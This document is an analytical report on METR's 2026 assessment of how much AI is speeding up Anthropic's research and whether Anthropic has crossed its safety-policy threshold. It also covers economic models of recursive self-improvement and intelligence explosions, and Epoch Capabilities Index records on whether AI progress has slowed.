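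Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it relied heavily on scores and records the company supplied. Two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting data for METR, analysing it and commenting on the work. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic turned down a few requests for data and that METR described the information it received as relatively narrow.

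Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety work. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the member's work. Bot Mutiny adds that METR acknowledged another source of pressure, since it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

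METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed some material before publication, including intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who responded for Anthropic, said in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat that revealing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but it leaves the public version with the least detail on what caused the speed-up. The removed evidence would not make the answer obvious, because METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

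### How large the speed-up is

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The scores METR used cover three unreleased models, whose training runs finished between July and October 2026.

METR's overall judgement also draws on the redacted evidence. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Most of the METR staff on the project held this view, though they disagreed about parts of the evidence. They had started out sceptical. METR explains that a large acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and progress has depended on growing compute (the assessment is reprinted in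 German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*).

The estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. If the recent pace is the same in both comparisons, the earlier pace must be about 36% higher when other developers are included (1.9/1.4 ≈ 1.36). METR offers two explanations. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, in which case its slow start exaggerates the speed-up. Or its rivals may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks, which would have inflated their earlier scores and made 1.4 too low.

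Public data can help to decide between these. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result this way, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced by it.

A bigger model could also have caused a one-time jump. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that without this jump, the lasting pace of progress is about 1.4 times the old one. If Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as it would have made in 1.9 years at the old pace, about half a year's worth came from the jump. The coming year would then bring about 1.4 years' worth, unless something else changes.

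In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous writer dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways. With a jump at Mythos, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. With the change in slope starting ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, the ratio was 1.69.

| Comparison | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
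| METR's alternative ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| One-time jump at Mythos, Ord's reading | about 1.4 |
| One-time jump at Mythos, dprkay's reading | 1.63 |
| METR's judgement from all its evidence | about 2 (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) |

METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out one cause of a lasting change in slope. This doesn't fully answer Ord, because compute can grow at a steady average rate and still increase in large steps if a company trains a few modest models and then a very big one. dprkay suggests that Mythos may have been on the old compute trend while the Opus models released around the same time fell below it.

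Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the benchmark scores were just the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic left in, not the main reason for its conclusion. Rodriguez reports that the redacted evidence made METR take the twofold estimate more seriously. Readers have some reason to put the figure above 1.4, but only if they trust METR's judgement.

All of these ratios describe tasks with clear answers. METR lists the AECI's focus on such tasks as one reason it may have overestimated the speed-up, and notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. But the real speed-up could also be larger than the measured one if benchmarks miss some kinds of progress. METR points out that AI's scores on mathematics tests have not begun rising much faster, even though AI has started to make progress on famous unsolved problems.

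### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If the pace had doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI would therefore be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. The 80% is a judgement with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

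One researcher told METR that Anthropic had found promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked. METR learned that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people rather than working alone. It concluded that AI could not yet on its own make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

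Rodriguez notes that progress sped up around October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code on its own for hours. But researchers need time to learn a new tool, and the ideas it helps them find have to go through testing and training before they improve a finished model, so something other than this new ability probably caused the acceleration at first. METR accepts that other factors likely played a large role in late 2025 and thinks that AI's share grew afterwards.

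Hiring is one possible factor other than AI. Of the 11 researchers METR quotes, two mention it, and one of them considers it the most important factor, according to dprkay. A third prefers an explanation other than AI, which Anthropic redacted. Hiring could explain a faster trend only if Anthropic had begun to hire faster or to hire much better researchers, because steady staff growth would already be part of the old trend. A sudden breakthrough or a large new source of data could have started the speed-up, but Rodriguez reports that neither explains why it has lasted so long.

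### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

The exact size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that, under the policy's July 2026 version, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research, and if that doubling is plausibly attributable to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. By the time it reaches this point, Anthropic plans to be monitoring all of its internal AI development and to have made its models much harder to steal.

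In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its small sample and coarse questions, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all of the research itself.

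In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

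A factor of 1.97 is below 2, so Anthropic's public wording was accurate for that indicator. But the uncertainty was far larger than the gap of 0.03, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models covered in August was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

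thezvi also cites speed-ups from Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents it publishes with new models: at least 1.5 times in the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 times in the card for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller ones. These numbers don't form a trend, because 1.5 is a lower limit, 1.7 is an estimate, and the later rise to 1.9 came from including newer internal models.

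In early November, Anthropic warned investors in its listing prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The same week, Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, concluded that the company had already crossed it. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic declared in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on both the current pace and what it expected from its next models. It said it was evaluating the implications but did not say what it would do.

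The published scores could not have settled the matter. Treating the interval around METR's estimate of 1.9 as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the pace on the AECI had at least doubled. If AI accounts for only 80% of a doubling, AI alone has less than doubled the pace, and Cotra's summary of the conditions does not specify whether that is enough to meet them. The baseline is also uncertain, because the policy refers to the fastest sustained past rate and METR suspects that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow.

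The word "expect" makes the threshold easier to cross, because a company can meet it with a forecast before its measured pace doubles. Anthropic's declaration is still meaningful evidence, since the company has seen all the data and crossing the threshold creates work for it. But Anthropic was also selling shares at the time, and some investors may have welcomed news that its research was speeding up.

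### Why a twelvefold uplift is weak evidence

Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had given about half that number. The Indian Express reports that the numbers come from informal Slack polls and interviews. People who get a lot out of AI may be more likely to answer such a poll, and nobody measured how long their work would have taken without it.

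People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work, as METR found in a randomised trial. Between February and June 2025, it randomly assigned experienced open-source programmers' tasks to be done with or without AI tools. The programmers took about 20% longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them faster. Without random assignment, people might use AI mainly for tasks that suit it, which would make the tools look better than they are.

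The trial is a poor guide to how AI affects programmers now, because the tools have improved enormously. METR started a larger trial in August 2025 but later distrusted the results. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The larger trial therefore probably missed the people who gain most from AI, which would make the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. It also could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once, since they might spend the same hour on three tasks.

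There is no reliable trial of current tools, so researchers have mostly had to rely on surveys. In one published in May (METR, 2026), the median participant reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because AI makes some tasks quick enough to be worth doing, and those tasks are often not very valuable. A programmer who builds a handy chart in ten minutes instead of five hours has worked 30 times as fast, but on something she might otherwise have skipped.

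Survey participants also estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, during the months when METR's trial measured a slowdown. The two groups were different, so the comparison is rough, but if a typical participant had been 20% slower, like the programmers in the trial, the survey estimate would have been about 1.6 times too high. Correcting a twelvefold claim for an error of that size would still leave an uplift of more than sevenfold. The known bias is a reason to distrust the claim, but not to conclude that the true uplift is small.

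A more basic problem is that "12 times as productive" can mean different things. Suppose a researcher spends five hours of a ten-hour project writing code and five hours on everything else, such as discussing ideas and waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, the project takes about 5.4 hours, so the researcher gets only 1.8 times as much done. Someone asked about productivity could reasonably answer 12 or 1.8, depending on whether they thought of the coding or the whole project.

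*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a stricter definition of uplift. A fourfold uplift would mean that Anthropic gains as much from its current AI as it would, without AI, from every technical employee working four hours for each real hour. The extra time would have to cover thinking, meetings and writing as well as coding. The essay describes a fourfold uplift of this kind as very unlikely for Mythos, so 12 on the same definition is a very large claim. Cotra calculates that a doubled pace might require a labour uplift of about 10, but she calls that estimate very uncertain.

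Records of output avoid the problem of self-reports but have their own weaknesses. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) tried several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone give researchers more than a twofold uplift. That result assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. This is a strong assumption because agents can easily write long-winded code, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

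### Measures of automation

Anthropic also tracks how much of its research work Claude leads. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August, with people still supervising. Claude models rated the work, so a change in how they rate it could be mistaken for a change in who leads it.

A rising share does not translate directly into faster research. If the 26% refers to working time, and Claude's part takes no human time, people are left with 74% of the work and can finish about 1.35 times as much (1/0.74). Time spent supervising Claude lowers that figure, while AI's help with the other 74% raises it, and METR's interviews suggest that this help matters more at present. Claude may also have taken over the easiest quarter of the work, in which case the hardest steps would still take people as long as before.

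OpenAI's estimates of how often agents complete research tasks alone roughly doubled or more between March and October, but they also don't measure how much faster its research is going. By dprkay's reading of an OpenAI graph, daily spending on agents doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to about $7,500 for a researcher at the 90th percentile of spending. That would come to almost $1.9 million over 250 working days.

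If OpenAI's real cost is a tenth of the list price, as dprkay assumes, it comes to about $190,000 a year. That might be worth paying for a modest gain in an expensive researcher's output. So heavy spending shows that OpenAI finds agents useful, but the spending would make sense even if agents fell far short of doubling the pace of research.

Some analyses of the data show little or no speed-up. Naam found slower growth on OpenAI's real research tasks than benchmarks had predicted, and public models from all developers improved at a steady pace on Epoch AI's index up to June 2026. That steady pace would be surprising if research speed had doubled across the whole industry by early 2026. It is more consistent with a speed-up that was partly Anthropic catching up, or with one too recent to have reached public models by June.

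## Whether faster research can keep speeding itself up

The doubled pace at Anthropic could be a one-time increase or an early stage of a continuing rise. That depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next. If each gain leads to a further gain half as large, the further gains soon become negligible and the pace levels off, but if each leads to one at least as large, the pace keeps rising. Published estimates indicate that each gain currently leads to a smaller one, but they rest on very little data, and the effect of each gain on the next seems to be getting stronger.

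In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue that it might not, because research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Progress could slow even if AI did all the research. They instead study self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI capabilities grow ever faster without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power.

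### The standard model

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply a standard equation from the economics of innovation to AI:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is the amount of research labour. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, *g* = *E*^λ / *A*^β. The exponent λ sets how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If both exponents are 1, a company that has tripled its efficiency needs three times as many researchers to keep the same growth rate.

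Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Algorithms that are twice as efficient let the company run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*. The growth rate becomes *g* = *k*^λ × *A*^(λ−β). It rises with *A* only if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1. Economists call *r* the returns to research.

The table works through one case on each side of that line. Both start with efficiency doubling in 4.5 months.

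| Doubling of efficiency | *r* = 1.39 (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01) | *r* = 0.67 (λ = 0.80, β = 1.20) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 5.9 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 7.8 months |
| Ninth | 0.5 months | 41 months |
| All nine together | 17 months | 13 years |

Chan and colleagues' own values put *r* above 1. With those values, the pace rises more than tenfold in about a year and a half, and a year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The equation also gives infinitely many doublings within 19 months, which is physically impossible, so the model must fail before then.

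Those values are averages of estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill. If doubling the research input doubles efficiency, *r* is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, *r* is 2. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals for two of the three include values below 1.

The central estimates may also be too high. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by about 2.6, which is surprising when researchers often duplicate each other's work. Computing power was growing quickly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more compute. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, the pace would hardly change after full automation. On the other hand, *r* would be higher if the estimates included improvements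 made after pretraining, which most leave out, or if a more capable AI researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

### How strong the feedback is now

AI does not yet do all of the research, so a gain in efficiency currently adds less to research effort than the model of full automation assumes. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort yields better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link in this loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Multiplying the three elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop, *f*. Acceleration sustains itself if *f* is above 1.

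They estimate that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which implies that a 1% increase in effort raises efficiency by 1% (an elasticity of 1). From Epoch AI's data, they estimate that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's ECI score. The loop therefore reaches the threshold if each additional ECI point raises research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

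The observed increase in uplift is about 9% per point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, and the company's staff reported a fourfold uplift in 2026, compared with roughly none at the start. An increase of 9% per point, compounded over 16 points, is a factor of four. The 9% rate puts *f* at about 0.56.

The true *f* may be lower than 9%, because staff probably overestimate their uplift and faster people do not make experiments run any faster. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from barely useful to very useful, so the latest models may add more per point. The threshold is also uncertain. The ECI's recent growth of 14 points a year implies a threshold of about 19% per point if efficiency grows 3-fold a year, and about 11% if it grows 60-fold, the top of the published range. METR (2026), a July note by two of the paper's authors, calls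 the calibration "very loose" and says a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. If each gain leads to a further gain *f* times as large, the total is 1 + *f* + *f*² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − *f*) when *f* is below 1. With *f* at 0.5, half the threshold, the pace eventually doubles and remains at that level, provided staff and computing power keep growing at their old rates.

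| Basis of the estimate | Strength of the loop (*f*) | Pace it settles at, relative to no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Naam's view that the loop must be 5 to 10 times stronger | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.1 to 1.25 times |
| METR's best guess that AI speeds up Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times | 0.41 | 1.7 times |
| Cunningham and colleagues' calibration | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| A loop just below the threshold | 0.9 | 10 times |

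Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. A loop that weak would raise the pace by a quarter at most, which is hard to reconcile with METR's later assessment of Anthropic. The figure for METR, *f* = 0.41, assumes that the pace has already settled, so *f* is higher if recent models have not yet had their full effect. A tenfold pace that never rose further, as in the last row, would still be an enormous change.

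The loop can also weaken as AI uses up the improvements it is good at finding. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%, and even making it free would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They point to a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, much sooner than it does for people.

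### Cotra's calculation

Cotra begins from the assumption that Anthropic's overall progress has doubled and works backwards to how much AI must be helping its researchers.

Cotra assumes that capability grows with effective compute. Training compute is still growing at its old rate, so algorithmic efficiency must supply all the additional growth. If efficiency used to account for half of total growth, it must now improve three times as fast as before, and if it accounted for two thirds, 2.5 times as fast. She widens the range to 2–3 times because the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

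Cotra then estimates how much more labour that requires. She treats researchers' labour and the compute for experiments that test their ideas as equally important to finding new algorithms, so research effort is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). With the same experiment compute, doubling research effort takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. The labour uplift must therefore have been between 4 and 9 when the faster pace began.

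Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Suppose a company's human labour and experiment compute both triple each year, which is just enough to triple algorithmic efficiency. For efficiency to improve twice as fast, it must grow ninefold a year, and so must research effort. Because effort scales with the square root of both labour and compute, compute contributes a factor of √3, and total labour must grow 27-fold to contribute the remaining factor of about 5.2. Human labour provides a factor of 3 of that growth, so the uplift from AI must grow ninefold a year. From a starting value of 4, it would reach 10 in five months.

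Cotra estimates that the uplift is now about 10, though she thinks it could be substantially more or less. She notes that this is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because her method could have produced anything from about 4 to well over 10.

If the uplift keeps growing as models improve, progress will accelerate further. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, sooner than in most outside forecasts, including the AI 2027 scenario. But her calculation estimates the present uplift. Predicting runaway growth also requires assuming that the next models will add enough uplift to outpace the growing difficulty of research.

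The answer also depends heavily on the inputs. If the lasting speed-up is 1.4 instead of 2, as Toby Ord suggests, and efficiency used to supply half of growth, efficiency has to improve only 1.8 times as fast, which lowers the required uplift at the start from 9 to 3.2. The equal weighting matters even more. Making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast takes an uplift of only 2.8 to 5.2 if labour has a weight of two thirds, but 8 to 27 if its weight is one third. If labour's weight is low, AI must already be helping a great deal, but further help will bring less.

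### Whether AI labour can replace experiments

Cotra's formula also fixes how easily labour can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In her formula, σ is 1, so more labour always helps, but by less and less. If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of experiment compute eventually caps research, however many AI researchers there are. The table shows research effort relative to the start, with equal initial weights and no increase in compute.

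| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 (Cotra's assumption) | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that time. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have bought much more compute per employee as a result. They did, and the estimate of σ was 2.58, which means labour can readily replace compute.

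But an experiment has to be large enough to be informative, and the models companies want to improve have grown enormously. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis using the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford instead of its raw research compute. The cost of such an experiment has risen faster than researchers' pay. The new estimate was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments.

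The data are too limited to show which result is right, with only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. In an Epoch AI estimate for the same company and year, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experiments used 90% of research and development compute and final training runs used only 10%. The categories may not match exactly, but the gap is large. Assuming a constant ratio also holds the number of near-frontier experiments fixed, which weakens the analysis that found a bottleneck more than the other.

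Much therefore depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that better methods might let them extrapolate more. But some improvements, including the transformer design behind today's language models, help large models much more than small ones, so a small test would understate their value.

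METR's assessment of Anthropic bears on this dispute. If σ were 0.5 and labour and compute had equal initial weights, no amount of AI labour could more than double research effort, and algorithms could hardly be improving 2.5 times as fast. Either the bottleneck is weaker than σ = 0.5 implies, or Anthropic's experiment compute has also grown faster than before. METR found no significant bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the work and was not confident.

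Even without a ceiling, a limited supply of compute for experiments can prevent runaway growth. Under Cotra's equal weighting, only half of λ applies to labour. If Ho and Whitfill's average λ of 1.40 reflects labour and compute growing together, labour's part is 0.70, well below the β of 1.01. Fully automated research on a fixed number of chips would then slow down over time. Cotra's weighting implies a large uplift today but a lower chance of an explosion from software alone. Runaway growth could still happen if AI researchers improved more in quality than the model allows, or if the number of chips kept growing.

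### The case made by Hinton, Bengio and others

Chan and colleagues' paper has 22 authors, including the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI advances into months or less. They think software alone could possibly produce one, but call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. They think gains from automation have not yet reached the necessary threshold but are probably approaching it. They cite the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues for this, so their view does not independently confirm that estimate.

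They expect much more automation in the next few years and say that even full automation in that time deserves serious attention. Full automation would bring a large one-time increase in labour, whatever happened afterwards. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and AI agents use about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's models. The 17-month calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out this increase, so progress could jump sharply even if *r* is below 1.

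Tasks that only people can do would limit that jump. If people must still do a tenth of the work one step at a time, research can go at most ten times as fast, however cheap AI becomes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this limit in a model where better technology both gets more AI labour from the same chips and reduces the number of tasks that need a person. The model leaves out experiment compute, so it cannot settle the dispute over that bottleneck.

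Time is another limit, since a frontier training run can take three months or more. In the table of doublings, the ninth doubling in the fast case takes about two weeks, which is impossible if each doubling needs a new run of that length. Developers could shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving an existing model. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) concludes that growth towards infinity at a finite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. But growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, so a minimum time per generation would not by itself rule out an acceleration.

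Other critics doubt that the returns are high enough. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, an overview of the debate, reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress takes increasing research spending, and conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find. Naam adds that accelerating progress would take exponentially more compute and money. Progress could still compound, because ideas also get harder to find in the case where *r* is 1.39. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved very suddenly by working persistently on problems people had left unsolved. That comparison is strongest for improvements a computer can check quickly, which are also the most likely to produce only a temporary burst of growth.

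### Observations that would separate the outcomes

The pace of the next few generations of models is the most direct evidence. If Anthropic's pace stayed near twice its old level throughout 2027, while its models kept improving and compute grew as before, the feedback would probably be below the threshold. If the pace rose to three and then four times the old level without faster growth in compute, compounding would be the better explanation. A growth spurt could look the same for a while, so it would also matter whether AI was improving every major part of training or only a few.

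Researchers could measure the feedback sooner by testing how much each new model adds to research. An Anthropic team could randomly assign some projects to the newest model and others to the previous one. A gain in research output well above 15% per ECI point would suggest that the loop had passed the threshold. The change from one model to the next is more informative than the total uplift. The reported rise in uplift from 6-fold to 12-fold exceeds 15% per point only if the models behind those figures are less than five points apart and the extra productivity translates fully into research effort.

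Companies could settle the dispute over experiments by randomly giving some teams more AI labour and others more compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Like Chan and colleagues, they also want companies to disclose how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. OpenAI has said the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than before and progress is only somewhat faster, the returns to research are lower than the historical estimates.

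A slowdown in the supply of chips would test whether AI labour can replace experiments. If it can, algorithms should keep improving quickly even when compute grows more slowly; otherwise, their progress should slow too. Todd also suggests watching the price of compute, because better algorithms would raise it by making each chip more valuable. But prices also rise when demand for AI exceeds what companies can serve, as happened in 2026, so they are weaker evidence than a direct measurement of research output.

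## Whether progress has ever slowed

AI progress has slowed at least once. For about a year after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no model did much better than GPT-4. There has been no similar slowdown since spring 2024, although commentators have announced a plateau several times.

People who say that AI is slowing may mean that the frontier has stopped rising, that it is rising more slowly, that companies are releasing better models less often, or that people and firms are slow to use them. One of these can happen without the others. In 2023, for example, companies released dozens of models, but the frontier barely rose.

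### Counting the record year by year

The table below shows the highest Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score among models released by each anniversary of GPT-4's release, using scores Epoch AI published on 1 September 2026. The last row adds GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put at 166 later that month.

| Period | Record at the start | Record at the end | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
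| March 2023 to March 2024 | 126.2 (GPT-4) | 126.5 (Claude 3 Opus) | 0.3 |
| March 2024 to March 2025 | 126.5 | 142.7 (o1) | 16.2 |
| March 2025 to March 2026 | 142.7 | 158.6 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 15.9 |
| March to September 2026 (six months) | 158.6 | 166 (GPT-6 Astra) | about 7 |

The last row is approximate because it combines two editions of the index. Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so new results can change the scores of old models. GPT-5.4 Pro rose from 157.9 points in the earlier table to 158.6 in September, and Claude Fable 5 rose from 161.0 to 162.5. Changes of this size matter when measuring a six-month gain, but they are too small to explain the difference between 0.3 points and 16.

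The choice of starting date matters more. If each year starts on 12 September instead of 14 March, the yearly gains since 2023 are 10, 13 and 16 points. The slow year disappears and progress seems to accelerate steadily, mainly because OpenAI released o1-mini on 12 September 2024, just in time to count towards the first year. Progress did still slow for a time, since the record barely moved between GPT-4's release and the spring of 2024.

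GPT-4's score is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 scored only 121.9. If the original version scored that low too, the record rose by 4.6 points in the slow year, which is still less than a third of the next year's gain.

Other developers made rapid progress during the lull, so the field as a whole was not at a standstill. In Epoch AI's table, the best model from any company except OpenAI scored 109.7 in March 2023 and 126.5 a year later, a gain of almost 17 points. The table leaves out models from before 2023, so it may miss a stronger early rival. Catching up is also easier than leading, because a follower already knows that a method can work.

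The latest scores show no slowdown. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November. The model has an ECI score of 173.4, according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is second with 169.8. Epoch AI's trend line reaches about 168 at that date, with a 90% range of 164 to 174 for a new record. Fable 5.2 is near the top of that range, which is good evidence against a slowdown but only weak evidence that progress is speeding up.

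### Smaller steps, more often

Companies now overtake each other far more often than they did in 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the ECI has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median leader held it for about seven weeks. The record rose by about 36 points in total, an average of about two points per change.

Someone who tries every new model may see little change from one to the next, even when a year's progress is large. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. On that basis, a two-point improvement lets a model complete tasks about a third longer, while a year's gain of 14 points lets it complete tasks about seven times as long.

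The longest recent wait for a new record was about twelve weeks, from Claude Fable 5's record in June 2026 to early September. Some developers deliberately paused part of their training that summer. The wait was still shorter than o1's lead, which lasted just over three months from December 2024.

### Three announcements of a plateau

In November 2024, The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that leading developers were getting less improvement than they had hoped from larger pretraining runs. The ECI record rose from 136.6 to 153.1 over the next year, one of the fastest in the index. Todd notes that people had also said pretraining was hitting a wall in early 2024, just as Epoch AI's faster trend began.

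The reports were largely right about pretraining, but it was a mistake to conclude from one method's smaller gains that AI as a whole would slow down.

GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm the reports in February 2025. OpenAI had used a larger pretraining run, but the model scored five points below o1. It still scored nearly nine points above the original GPT-4o, so the extra pretraining had probably helped, but the model was expensive. Within seven weeks, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1, which was far cheaper and scored almost the same, and o3, which scored 147.1.

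GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's reliance on scale, called it underwhelming. It scored 150.0, only 2.5 points above the previous record, because OpenAI had already released much of the improvement since GPT-4 in o1 and o3. The score was almost exactly on Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, which gives 150.1 for the day of GPT-5's release. Epoch AI also compared GPT-5 with GPT-4 on the leading benchmarks of its time and found dramatic improvements.

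The record rose by another 12.5 points in the year after GPT-5. That is slightly below the average of 14, but the year ended during the summer gap between records. By November 2026, the total gain since GPT-5 was 23 points.

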